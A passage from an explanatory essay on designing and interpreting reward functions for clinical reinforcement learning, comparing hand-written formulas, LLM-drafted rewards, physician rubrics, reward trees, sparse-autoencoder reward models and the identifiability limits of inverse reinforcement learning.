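| Carbon dioxide pressure in arterial blood | 28 to 55 mmHg | 2 |
| Mean arterial pressure | 60 to 109 mmHg | 1 |
| Heart rate | 70 to 109 beats per minute | 1 |

The weights add up to 12, so a patient with only the pH out of range scores 10/12, or 0.83. Subtracting 1 means even a perfect hour earns nothing from this part of the formula. Otherwise the program could collect points by keeping a stable patient on the ventilator.

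The last term counts the days a patient spends alive and off the ventilator during the first month (28 or 30 days, depending on the definition). A patient who comes off permanently after 6 days has 24 ventilator-free days out of 30, which adds 0.8w to every hour of the recorded course. If the breathing tube has to go back in on day 8, the count is only 2.

Yousuf and colleagues compared this reward with one that gave +100 for survival and −100 for death. They checked whether the program assigned higher long-term values to courses in which patients spent more time within the safe ranges. The correlation was 0.37 with the new reward and −0.04 with the survival reward. Adding the range score to the survival reward raised the correlation only to 0.04, because a range score of at most 1 per hour is small next to the 200-point gap between survival and death. Under all three rewards, the program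 assigned lower values to longer periods on the ventilator, with correlations between −0.31 and −0.33. These results show that the program took the range score into account, but they don't show that patients would do better.

In *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions*, a 2026 version of the work, Yousuf, Li and colleagues chose the reward by multi-objective optimisation, which compares candidate rewards on several goals at once. They report that this gave the clinical goals more equal consideration.

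### Errors in a written reward

Experts can write a bad reward, and several parts of this one are open to dispute. Three of the seven measurements concern oxygen and together carry half the weight. The safe range for oxygen pressure is 55 to 80 mmHg, but Chang and colleagues judged their learned curves against a normal range of about 75 to 100. A reading of 90 would therefore be too high under this reward, even though it falls within their normal range.

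The doctors whose records trained the program had also aimed for higher oxygen pressures, or at least reached them. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* (Theilen, Huhle and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 101 mmHg for these patients. Yousuf and colleagues cite evidence that both low and high oxygen pressures are associated with more deaths, so the written range may be right and common practice wrong. This is a good argument for writing the reward by hand, because a program that inferred its goals from these records might have treated the higher levels as the doctors' goal.

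The range score also deducts the same points for a pH of 7.29 as for a pH of 6.9, although the second is far more dangerous. Once a patient's pH is out of range, the score does not penalize the program for letting it get worse.

The count of ventilator-free days can also be higher for a patient who dies than for one who survives. Under the printed definition, a patient who comes off the ventilator on day 6 and dies on day 29 has 23 such days, while one who comes off on day 10 and survives has 20. Yousuf and colleagues chose this definition to distinguish patients who die on the ventilator from those who come off it first. Other researchers assign zero days to anyone who dies within the month.

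Giving the bonus every hour can even reward longer ventilation. Suppose two patients' measurements stay in range throughout, so the bonus is their only source of points. One comes off the ventilator after a day and the other after five days, and both survive. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Yousuf and colleagues used for one of their programs, the first patient's return is about 20.7w and the second's about 58.4w. They argue that the bonus doesn't encourage long ventilation because it shrinks to zero by the end of the month, but over the first week or so, the extra hours add more to the return than the shrinking bonus takes away.

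The effect probably matters little for typical patients. The estimated return of the doctors' treatment was −8.83, which suggests that an average hour lost points and that a shorter course scored better. The effect could matter for patients who are easy to keep in range, and they may also be the patients who are ready to come off the ventilator.

Supporters of written rewards can reply that a reader can find all these problems with a calculator. The definition of ventilator-free days takes one line to change. The hourly bonus is harder to fix, because Yousuf and colleagues also tried giving it once at the end and found that the results then depended heavily on w. Basu and colleagues draw practical guidelines from past cases. They also want journals and conferences to treat this kind of work as research in its own right, with published designs and shared benchmarks, so that other people look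 for the errors.

The IntelliLung team has planned a study of 530 patients that will hide the program's advice from the doctors. The main result will be the share of time the doctors' settings fall within the recommended ranges (Theilen et al.). High agreement would not show that the reward is right, and low agreement might mean that the program is working as intended, if it recommends less oxygen than doctors usually give.

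### Drafting the formula with a language model

*medR* uses a large language model for the drafting and has clinicians review part of its work. The model first receives a summary of each recorded variable, including how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with death and treatment. It then selects the variables that matter for the disease and gives a reason for each. The team runs this step several times, keeps the variables chosen in enough runs, and asks clinicians to check the choices and reasons.

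The language model then writes a number of candidate rewards as computer code. They share this form:

R = γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) − λC(treatment)

Φ is a health score, C is the cost of the treatment, and λ sets how much that cost matters. The formula has three components:

- *Survival* raises the health score when the chosen variables are close to healthy values.
- *Confidence* gives a measurement less weight as it gets older, so a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago counts for less than a new one.
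- *Competence* subtracts points for more intensive treatment.

The health score also shrinks over time, to discourage unnecessarily long stays. Ignoring that and the discount factor, the program earns 0.2 points, minus a penalty for treatment, when a patient's health score rises from 0.4 to 0.6. It earns nothing more if the patient stays at 0.6 for another hour. This is meant to prevent the program from collecting points for a patient who is stable but not improving.

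The difference between the two health scores has the same form as the shaping term in Fu and colleagues' method, so the return over a whole course depends only on the first and last health scores and the treatment costs. Two patients with the same treatment, length of stay, and first and last health scores therefore earn the same return, even if one spent two days in shock and the other was stable throughout. A clinician could read every line of the code and not notice this.

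The team cannot try the candidates on patients, so it compares the total reward of each recorded course with three other measures:

| Selection measure | A good candidate gives higher totals to patients who |
|---|---|
| Survival | survived, and whose organ-failure score stayed close to its level on admission |
| Confidence | had more recent measurements |
| Competence | moved towards healthy values with smaller doses |

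Each measure is a correlation, so 1 is the best possible result. The software discards any candidate that another beats on all three measures, then picks the remaining candidate closest to the ideal scores. For sepsis, the *medR* reward scored 0.68 for survival, 0.57 for confidence and 0.69 for competence. A version without the difference between health scores reached 0.44, 0.50 and 0.65.

These checks are weaker than they seem. The language model had instructions to write rewards with the same three components, so its candidates should do well on these checks. As printed, the survival measure can also reduce a patient's credit when their organs recover, because it gives credit for each hour in which the organ-failure score is close to its admission level. This may be a misprint, since the accompanying text refers only to increases in the score.

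The team then trained policies for sepsis (7,501 patients), ventilation (2,168) and dialysis (857). It evaluated them all with a separate reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, so that no policy was graded by its own reward. On sepsis, the best *medR* policy scored −12.4 and a policy trained on organ-failure scores alone scored −13.1, with overlapping confidence intervals. On dialysis, the intervals of all the trained policies overlapped. *medR* clearly outperformed the handwritten rewards only on ventilation, where it scored about −19 and the best handwritten reward scored −24.3.

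DeepSeek-R1's reward also scored the clinicians' own sepsis treatment at −54.5, far below most of the trained policies. These scores can't show whether the policies had found much better treatment or the reward favours the kind of policy that training produces.

### Physician-written rubrics

Physicians can also write rewards for chatbots that answer health questions. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) pairs test conversations with physician-written rubrics that list criteria for judging a reply. Each criterion is worth a number of points, which is negative for undesirable content. A language model decides which criteria the reply meets, and the points for those criteria are added up. HealthBench is a test, but developers can use the same kind of total as a training reward.

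A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 10 points for advising emergency care and 4 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and subtract 8 for suggesting a drug without asking about allergies. A reply that advises emergency care but suggests a drug without asking either question scores 2. A physician who finds that too generous can change the −8 to −12 without changing the other criteria.

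A rubric is therefore close to an editable weighted sum. However, rewording a criterion, like editing the instructions in CN-PR, may change the language model's decisions unexpectedly. Many criteria also apply to only one conversation, so a physician may have to make the same correction many times.

### Leaving the weights open

All these rewards set a fixed trade-off between outcomes, although people disagree about what it should be. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* cites a survey about six features of treatment with cholesterol-lowering drugs. Patients cared most about avoiding liver damage, and next about how and how often they had to take the drug. Health providers ranked those last two features lowest.

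A program can avoid choosing between them by working out the best treatment for every possible weighting. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy explain how in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), using data from a trial of schizophrenia drugs, some of which control symptoms well but cause weight gain. Suppose three drugs have these scores out of 100, where higher is better:

| Drug | Controlling symptoms | Avoiding weight gain |
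|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 70 |
| C | 66 | 45 |

If a patient gives symptoms a weight of w and weight gain a weight of 1 − w, drug A is worth 80w + 30(1 − w), or 30 + 50w, and drug B is worth 70 − 10w. The two are equal at w = 2/3, so A is better for patients whose w is above 2/3, and B is better for those whose w is below 2/3. The doctor only needs to find out whether the patient's w is above or below 2/3.

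With several stages of treatment, the program works backwards from the last. Plotted against the weighting, each drug's value is a straight line, and the best available value follows the highest line, bending at two thirds. One stage earlier, the program averages these bent lines over the conditions the patient might reach, which gives another line made of straight pieces. It can store the bends and get an exact answer for every weighting instead of training a new policy for each. The number of pieces can grow quickly with more stages or outcomes.

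In this example, no set of weights ranks drug C first. Yet a patient could reasonably want it as a compromise, because it controls symptoms better than B and causes less weight gain than A. A weighted sum can't represent a wish to avoid doing badly on either outcome, so leaving the weights open doesn't cover every patient preference.

*PiPrO* takes a different approach to disagreement. It predicts an outcome, such as whether a patient will take a medicine as prescribed, and does not choose a sequence of treatments. A language model produces two numerical descriptions of each case, one from the community's point of view and one from the physician's. A small network turns each description into a score, and the program combines them:

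combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score

The program learns α from feedback. In a simulation with 10,000 invented cases, community feedback contained random errors. Physicians reviewed only some of the cases and were sometimes too optimistic that patients would take their medicine. More errors from the community lowered α, and more bias among physicians raised it. When both sources were poor, α stayed near 0.5.

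The α that best satisfied the two groups was often not the most accurate one. Predictions were best with α between about 0.4 and 0.6, but the program moved α towards 0 or 1 when only one source was unreliable. The simulation also tests errors more than conflicting values. Each case had one correct answer, and the groups disagreed only because one or both were mistaken about it, whereas a patient's dislike of daily injections is not a mistake. Because *PiPrO* applies a single α to every case, it also produces one fixed compromise, which Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy's method avoids.

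Leaving the weights open makes more work for the people using the program. A doctor treating septic shock at night has little time to study trade-offs, and the patient may be unconscious. One answer is to ask the patient beforehand. *PiPrO* describes Latent Utility Q-Learning, which can estimate a patient's weights from questionnaire answers. Asking beforehand suits chronic disease better than emergencies.

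Another answer is to use a set-valued policy, which *PiPrO* also describes. It offers the clinician only treatments whose expected returns are nearly equal, so the clinician can choose among them on grounds the reward leaves out, such as cost or side effects. But someone still has to define the reward used to compare treatments, and a treatment that scores much worse under it will not appear, even if the patient would prefer it.

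### Checking the recommended treatments

Clinicians might also leave the reward to the engineers and check the program's recommendations instead, which requires a policy short enough to read. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the policy short by concentrating on situations where doctors disagree. If nearly all doctors treat a certain kind of patient the same way, the program follows them and makes no recommendation of its own.

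The data came from 15,653 intensive care stays in MIMIC-III, divided into one-hour steps. The program had four options: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both. For each hour when the mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg, it searched for very similar patients, using variables that predicted doctors' choices and others that clinicians considered important. If at least 20 similar patients had received one treatment and at least 20 another, the hour counted as a decision point. The program then grouped similar decision points, which reduced 102,844 hours of training data to 19 "decision regions".

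There are only 19 regions, so the whole policy fits in one chart. Other charts show the average condition of the patients in each region, how their measurements changed after each treatment and which region they moved to next. The team computed three policies, using rewards based on survival, the chance of death and blood pressure.

Much of the advice made clinical sense, such as giving less treatment to patients with milder low blood pressure, but some did not. In two regions, the policy favoured giving both fluids and vasopressors to patients who had already received high doses of vasopressors. In one of these regions, patients had also received a lot of fluid and needed extra oxygen, so doctors may have limited further fluids to keep fluid out of the lungs. In the two regions with the lowest blood pressure, two of the three policies recommended no treatment at all. Zhang and colleagues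 suggest that the program had learned that treatment made little difference to patients this ill.

Clinicians found these problems by reading the policy, without looking at the reward. Their feedback led to changes, including new variables and the restriction to pressures below 65. However, the 19 regions cover only whether to give each treatment, not how much. A policy that also set doses would be harder to fit on a chart.

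### What a policy leaves unexplained

A doctor may be able to read a policy and still not know its goal. Zhang and colleagues' three policies were largely similar despite their different rewards, so for most regions a doctor could not have told from the recommendations which reward the program was using. This similarity can be reassuring, because the advice in those regions does not depend on the exact wording of the goal. But a doctor could approve the policy for its good advice there without learning which goal determines the advice in the other regions.

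For example, in one region of patient states with borderline low blood pressure and otherwise normal readings, the blood pressure policy recommended a vasopressor, as doctors tended to do, while the other two policies recommended no treatment. A doctor who sees the vasopressor recommendation cannot tell whether the program predicts that the drug will save lives or only improve a reading.

The doctors' records are no more informative. Zhang and colleagues read the notes on 50 patients whose treatment differed from the program's advice. The notes contained plans such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated", but no reasons for particular decisions.

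Supporters of this approach can answer that clinicians most need to approve the treatments a program recommends, rather than its goals, because the treatments are what patients receive. Clinicians can also check what the program predicts will happen. *Trajectory Inspection*, a method tested on sepsis, picks out cases in which a program recommends surprisingly aggressive treatment or predicts a surprisingly good outcome. Clinicians then compare the simulated course with what happened in hospital. An implausible recovery may reveal a fault in the model of the patient that inspecting the reward or the policy would not.

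### Policies built from common practice

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) starts from a readable model of what doctors already do. A decision tree sorts patients into groups that tend to receive similar treatment. The simplest version of the new policy gives every patient in a group that group's most common treatment.

Suppose doctors gave drug A to 50% of the patients in a group, drug B to 30% and drug C to 20%. The simplest policy always recommends A. A looser policy keeps the two most common drugs, rescales their shares to 62.5% for A and 37.5% for B, and lets the doctor choose between them. A third policy recommends whichever of the common drugs had the best average outcome among the patients who received it.

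Patients with a chronic disease often stay on the same drug for a long time, and a single tree would use most of its branches to capture this. Matsson and colleagues therefore use one tree to predict whether the patient will change drugs and another to predict the new drug. If the first tree gives a 20% chance of a change, and the second gives two alternative drugs probabilities of 60% and 40%, the patient has an 80% chance of staying on the current drug and chances of 12% and 8% of moving to the others.

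This approach also makes off-policy evaluation more reliable, because the records contain many patients who received the recommended treatment. *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (2024) adds that a readable model of current practice can help identify recommendations that have too little support in the records. Matsson and colleagues tested their policies on sepsis and on rheumatoid arthritis, the latter with 1,565 patients. They report that the policies had higher estimated values than current practice on average, while estimates for policies from offline reinforcement learning were too uncertain to be very useful. They do not claim that their policies are certain to improve on current practice.

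The simplest version needs no reward during training, but it copies the habits of the doctors in the records. If most of them give too much fluid to a certain kind of patient, the policy will recommend too much for all such patients, including those whose doctors would have given less. Using outcomes to choose among the common treatments could correct this, provided the tree accounts for the reasons sicker patients receive different drugs. But choosing by outcome requires a reward again, because someone has to decide which outcome to average and how to weigh a longer life against side effects.

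## How much accuracy an interpretable reward gives up

A team that wants a learned reward has to decide whether to accept a less accurate formula in exchange for one that doctors can read. "Accurate" can mean at least four things here:

- *Predicting decisions*: a policy trained on the reward chooses the treatments that doctors chose.
- *Ranking*: of two trajectories, the reward gives the higher return to the one an expert prefers.
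- *Recovery*: in a simulation where researchers wrote the true reward themselves, the learned reward resembles it.
- *Outcomes*: patients do better under the resulting policy.

Patients benefit only from the last of these, which is also the hardest to estimate from records. Studies mostly report the others, and a reward can do well on one and badly on another. For example, Chang and colleagues' linear reward predicted doctors' decisions as well as the additive one, even though it scored deeper coma as better.

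Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the learned reward orders correctly. Suppose five treatments would lead to clinical courses with true values of 10, 9, 8, 7 and −20 points, which form ten pairs. One learned reward reverses the order of the four good courses but ranks the disastrous one last. It orders 4 of the 10 pairs correctly, and a policy that maximises it picks the course worth 7. Another learned reward orders the four good courses correctly but ranks the disastrous one first. It orders 6 of the 10 pairs correctly, but a policy that maximises it picks the course worth −20.

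In synthetic experiments with language models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward's ranking accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. Rewards with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark pairs may mislead, because training applies the reward to the current policy's outputs, which may be very different from those in the benchmark. Doctors can compare only patient courses that resulted from real treatment, and a new policy may lead to others.

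Models of how patients respond to treatment have a similar problem. In *POPCORN*, Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2020) built such models with only a few hidden patient states, so that people could inspect them. On a sepsis simulator, the model that fitted the data best led to a policy barely better than random treatment, while a model trained only to produce a good policy did much better. But on records from 10,142 intensive care stays, a model trained only for policy made nonsensical forecasts of blood pressure and urine output, with errors several orders of magnitude larger than those of the other models. It also did badly when the team switched to a reward that penalised high lactate, which suggests that such models may fail if the reward is edited later.

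### What two curves cannot express

Suppose clinicians consider low blood pressure bad only when urine output is also poor:

| | Urine output normal | Urine output low |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure normal | 0 | 0 |
| Blood pressure low | 0 | −1 |

An additive reward has to produce these scores by adding a pressure curve, p, to a urine curve, u. The three zeros require that

p(normal) + u(normal) = 0
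p(low) + u(normal) = 0
p(normal) + u(low) = 0

Adding the second and third equations and subtracting the first gives p(low) + u(low) = 0. The table requires −1, so no two curves can reproduce the table, however much data the program has.

If the four combinations are equally common, the additive reward with the smallest squared error gives 0.25 when both measurements are normal, −0.25 when one is low and −0.75 when both are. It ranks the bad combination below the other three, so it agrees with the clinicians on every comparison where they have a preference. However, it also subtracts 0.5 points for low pressure in a patient with normal urine output. Suppose a vasopressor would restore that patient's pressure but have side effects that subtract 0.3 points. Treatment would then lower the true reward by 0.3 points but raise the additive reward by 0.2, so the policy would give a drug that the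 clinicians would have withheld.

Adding one pairwise term solves the problem. The curves for pressure and urine output both stay at zero, and the new term subtracts 1 from the reward when both are low. A tree with two splits and three leaves can represent the same reward.

The extra term makes the reward harder to read. For two continuous measurements, the term is a surface, usually drawn as a coloured grid. A reader who wants to know how a pressure of 60 affects the score must check the pressure curve and every grid that includes pressure. The 29 measurements in Chang and colleagues' reward form 406 pairs, each of which could have its own grid.

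Curves and grids can also split the same score in more than one way. The table above could come from a pressure curve that subtracts 1 for low pressure and a grid that adds 1 back when urine output is normal. A doctor who read only the curve would think that low pressure always lowers the score by 1. If the doctor then flattened the curve, low pressure with normal urine output would score +1, better than normal pressure.

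Software can limit the number of terms by penalising each one. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a method that minimises a model's error rate plus λ times its size. With λ = 0.01, a new term has to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point. A term for a dangerous combination that occurs in 0.5% of patients could never do that, so a clinician may want to add some terms regardless of their effect on average accuracy.

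### Trees trained like neural networks

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, compared differentiable decision trees with neural networks as reward functions learned from preferences. They used only non-clinical tasks: a simulated cart that balances a pole, grids of handwritten digits where each digit's reward equals its value, and two Atari games, Breakout and Beam Rider.

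Bewley and Lecue's reward trees split on yes-or-no questions, while Kalra and Brown's assign a probability of going left or right at each split. Using probabilities makes it possible to train the whole tree at once on comparisons, with the Bradley-Terry loss. The soft version of the resulting reward averages all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each, and the hard version uses only the most likely leaf. If a state has a 60% chance of reaching a leaf worth 1 and a 40% chance of reaching a leaf worth 0, the soft reward is 0.6 and the hard reward is 1. A reader can trace a score back to a few decisions only with the hard version.

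| Task and measure | Soft tree | Hard tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing, average score out of 200 | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 |
| Digits 0 to 3, share of best possible return | 98.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Digits 0 to 9, share of best possible return | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| Digits 0 to 9, comparisons ranked correctly | 90.8% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Breakout, average of the middle half of scores | 29.3 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
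| Beam Rider, average of the middle half of scores | 94.9 | 64.1 | 254.9 |

For the two video games, the table shows each tree's score under the better of two training methods. The network's low score at pole balancing came from three of its ten training runs, in which the policy seemed to forget what it had learned.

The trees did no worse than the network on the simplest task but much worse on the games. On the harder tasks, the trees that performed best were also the hardest to read. On the larger digit grid, the hard tree's ranking accuracy was 10.6 percentage points below the network's, but its return was only 4.8 points lower. The soft tree nearly matched the network there, but it had 16 leaves, and Kalra and Brown found it hard to work out how it sorted the digits.

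In exchange, the trees revealed errors. In the pole-balancing task, the program had to keep the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre of its track. The training examples came from random movements, in which the pole usually fell long before the cart reached its limit. A chart of the learned tree showed that it scored states mainly by the pole's angle and had no clear boundary for the cart's position.

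A policy trained on this tree still scored a perfect 200 from the usual starting point. When Kalra and Brown started the cart near the limit, the score fell to 7.7 with the hard tree and 8.8 with the soft one, while a policy trained on the true reward scored 172.0. They call this "silent misalignment". The neural network had the same fault and scored 20.7, but they found this only by training a policy and moving the simulated cart. Researchers can't run the equivalent test on patients.

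In Beam Rider, the tree gave no reward to images in which an enemy ship had just exploded. The explosion causes a yellow flash, and so does losing a life, which may be why the tree treated the flash as bad. Policies trained on either the trees or the network moved to one side of the screen and never fired. Kalra and Brown could find the error in the tree before training a policy, though they knew the games well and were looking for faults in their own trees.

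### Labelled features inside a neural network

Another approach keeps the neural network and makes part of it readable. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, did this with SARM, a reward model that scores answers written by language models. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The team put one halfway through a language model, removed the later layers and computed the reward as a weighted sum:

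r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

Here z is how strongly a feature is active and w is its weight. Another language model, GPT-4o, wrote a label for each feature based on passages that activated it. The feature labeled "harmful actions and advice", for example, had a negative weight.

To test an edit, the team chose the feature most closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for good answers to safety questions rose, while scores for all other answers hardly changed. The team did not train a language model on the edited reward, so the edit's effect on a model's behaviour is untested.

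The largest version of SARM scored 73.6 on a benchmark of ranking accuracy, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model. Two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2, with no conventional model of similar size for comparison. The benchmark's paper, *RewardBench 2* (2025), cautions that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

So SARM lost no accuracy at its largest size, but it is much harder to read than a set of curves. The version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 65,536 features, up to 192 of which can contribute to a single score. The labels can also be too narrow. One feature is labeled "ethical considerations", but it also activates on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Someone who raised its weight to encourage ethical answers might also reward polite endings.

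For patient data, each feature would have to correspond to one clinical condition and keep that meaning in other hospitals. If a feature labelled "fluid overload" were also active in patients with kidney failure, editing it would change their scores too. Doctors would have to check the labels against patients' records. The amount of data could also be a problem, since the SARM team trained its autoencoder on 50 million text sequences, while the data for the CN-PR sepsis reward covered 25,370 intensive care stays.

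### Testing explanations by changing the input

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) left the black-box reward unchanged and trained a separate language model to explain it. From pairs of answers that the reward had scored differently, this model generated possible reasons for the difference, such as a preference for step-by-step instructions. The researchers tested each reason by having a language model edit both answers. In this example, it added steps to the lower-scoring answer and removed them from the higher-scoring one, and it was told to change as little else as possible. The explanation passed if the first answer's score rose and the second's fell.

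The explainer was then trained on explanations that had passed and ones that had failed. Across three reward models and three versions of the explainer, 38% to 48% of its explanations for new pairs passed in both directions, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. More than half of the trained explainer's explanations therefore failed in at least one direction, though the rewriting may have caused some of these failures.

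Rudin argues that no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful, because one that was would be the model itself. She adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and nobody knows in advance which cases it gets wrong. The figures for *RewardExplainer* are far below 90%, although they measure whether individual reasons pass a test rather than how often an explanation predicts the score.

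Imperfect explanations can still help people find faults in a reward model. He et al. used them to identify six suspicious preferences in one model, including preferences for padding and polished language. They then created comparisons in which the worse answer had these qualities and retrained three reward models on them. Scores on a test of resistance to such tricks rose by 1.0 to 8.5 points, but training on the same number of ordinary comparisons produced well over half of that gain.

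This test would be easier in some ways with patient data, because a program can change a heart rate from 120 to 80 without rewriting any text. But measurements depend on each other. Lowering a patient's systolic pressure from 200 to 140 should also lower the mean pressure by about 20, and if the program changes only the systolic value, the reward will be scoring a patient who cannot exist. A useful test would need a reliable model of which measurements change together, and clinicians would have to agree that the altered patients were plausible. Even then, the test would show how the reward scores a change without establishing whether a treatment can cause it.

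### Structured data and treatment over time

Rudin rejects the assumption behind all these compromises, that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She calls it a "myth", particularly for structured data, where each variable, such as age or creatinine, has its own meaning. Once such data has been prepared, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. It uses more than 130 factors but is about as accurate as three rules based on age, sex and previous offences.

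She also argues that readable models can become more accurate because they help people notice problems in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger improvements came from interpreting the results, correcting the data and trying again.

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give a reason why an interpretable model may lose little accuracy. Many different models may have nearly the same error on a dataset, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. They accept that very small models almost always lose some accuracy, and that neural networks currently have an advantage on raw data, where a single pixel or word means little. They count images, sound, text, unprocessed medical records and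 time series as raw data. They argue, though, that neural networks for such data can be made interpretable too.

This makes treatment over time a harder case than Rudin's examples. Doctors' notes and continuous heart tracings are raw data. A team can convert some of this into structured variables, such as hours with a mean pressure below 65, but someone must first think of each variable. Errors also matter differently in rewards than in predictions. An error in a rare type of patient barely affects a predictor's average accuracy, but a policy trained to maximise a reward may steer patients towards states that the reward scores too highly. Rudin and colleagues list interpretable reinforcement learning among their ten open challenges.

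The reward network in CN-PR receives only structured data, so the method is less of an exception to Rudin's argument than its use of discharge summaries suggests. If her argument applies here, curves with a few pairwise terms could come close to the network's accuracy, but Tan and colleagues did not compare the two.

In the most direct clinical comparison, by Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, switching from a neural reward to a reward of ranges lowered agreement with doctors by almost seven percentage points. That result covers one readable form with five variables, and agreement did not distinguish Chang and colleagues' sensible reward from their absurd one. There appear to be no clinical studies that fit curves, trees and neural networks to the same doctors' comparisons and then judge the resulting policies on outcomes that none of the rewards includes.

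## Whether treatment records reveal what clinicians wanted

Even with more records, Chang and colleagues might not have been able to tell which of their two rewards for low blood pressure was right, because many different rewards can lead to exactly the same decisions.

In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything fits any treatment record, because every treatment then has the same return and whatever the doctors did was optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described this problem in the paper that introduced inverse reinforcement learning, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They suggested choosing the fitting reward that separates the observed decisions as clearly as possible from the alternatives. This rules out zero, but the rule is only a convenience and provides no evidence about what the doctors wanted.

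Methods that treat doctors' decisions as noisy also rule out a reward function that is zero everywhere, because under it doctors would choose at random. Other ambiguities remain.

### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that a certain kind of term can be added to any reward without changing the best policy:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

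Here s and s′ are the current and next states, and Φ (the *potential*) can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The shaping term in Fu and colleagues' method has the same form.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is either stable or low. Giving a vasopressor always makes the next state stable, and withholding it always makes the next state low. The discount factor is 0.9 and treatment continues indefinitely. Reward A gives one point whenever the next state is stable. Reward B is reward A with an added potential of −10 for the stable state and 0 for the low one:

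| Change over one step | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Stable to stable | 1 | 2 |
| Stable to low | 0 | 10 |
| Low to stable | 1 | −8 |
| Low to low | 0 | 0 |

Anyone reading reward B would think that the doctors wanted their patients to collapse, since it gives 10 points for a fall in pressure and takes away 8 for a recovery. But these are the returns for each decision, if the program chooses the best treatment at every later step:

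| Present state | Treatment now | Return under A | Return under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Vasopressor | 10 | 20 |
| Stable | None | 9 | 19 |
| Low | Vasopressor | 10 | 10 |
| Low | None | 9 | 9 |

The vasopressor is better by one point in both states under both rewards. The program gains 10 points for a collapse but later loses them, either when the patient recovers or through the points it misses while the pressure stays low. If doctors are noisy in the usual way, with α = 1, they will give the vasopressor 73% of the time under either reward. So even unlimited records could not show which reward the doctors had.

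*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives the exact conditions under which two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They may differ only by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and how they divide the same expected reward among the possible results of one treatment in one state. For example, if a dose is equally likely to leave a patient's blood pressure at 70 or 90, scoring these results 1 and 0 ranks policies the same way as scoring them 0 and 1, because the expected score is 0.5 either way.

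### Reading a curve as a motive

Many readable rewards score only the patient's resulting state, which excludes reward B because its scores also depend on the previous state. Even with this restriction, treatment records can fail to determine the curves that readers interpret. If fluids and vasopressors had no effect on creatinine, a penalty for high creatinine would lower the return of every treatment by the same amount, whether the penalty was 1 point or 100. The doctors' choices would not reveal its size, or even whether it should be a penalty or a bonus.

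If the treatments had no effect on creatinine, the program would still draw a creatinine curve, but its shape would come from the software's settings, chance, or errors in the model of how patients respond. The treatments do affect the kidneys, but often slowly, so the records give only weak evidence of whether clinicians were aiming for a particular creatinine level. This gives some support to the intensivist who doubted that creatinine belonged in Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's reward. Before interpreting any learned curve as a motive, a clinician would do well to ask whether the treatment can change that variable within the program's time horizon.

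Rewards that lead to the same decisions in the records can also lead to different ones when conditions change. If a team plans with a discount factor of 0.7, the best policy under reward A still always gives the vasopressor, while the best policy under reward B never does, because the penalty for the collapse comes later and now counts for less.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor or patients' response to treatment changes, none of the standard methods can guarantee that the reward they infer still leads to the right policy. This weakens Chang and colleagues' argument that goals transfer to other hospitals better than rules do. The doctors' real goals may well transfer, but the inferred reward may be a substitute that works only under the conditions in which the program learned it.

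### Wrong assumptions about the decision-maker

To infer a reward, a program needs a model of how goals lead to decisions, and any simple model of a doctor will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate asked which errors in the model matter. The strictest model, in which every decision is optimal, tolerates none. For the noisy model, in which better treatments are more likely, they assume unlimited data and find the following:

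| Wrong assumption | What the learned reward still gets right |
|---|---|
| How consistent doctors are (α) | The order of all policies, from best to worst |
| The pattern of doctors' lapses, if the best treatment is still the most common one in every state | The best policy |
| That the best treatment is the most common one in every state | Nothing guaranteed |
| The discount factor | Nothing guaranteed |
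| How patients respond to treatment | Nothing guaranteed |

The discount factor is the most awkward of these because, as Skalse and Abate observe, researchers usually choose it somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose a treatment has side effects worth −0.5 points now and a benefit worth 1 point ten steps later. A doctor with a discount factor of 0.9 values the benefit at 0.35 and declines the treatment. A program using a factor of 0.99 calculates the benefit as 0.90, so to explain the refusal it must infer that the doctor scores the side effects below −0.90, nearly twice the real figure.

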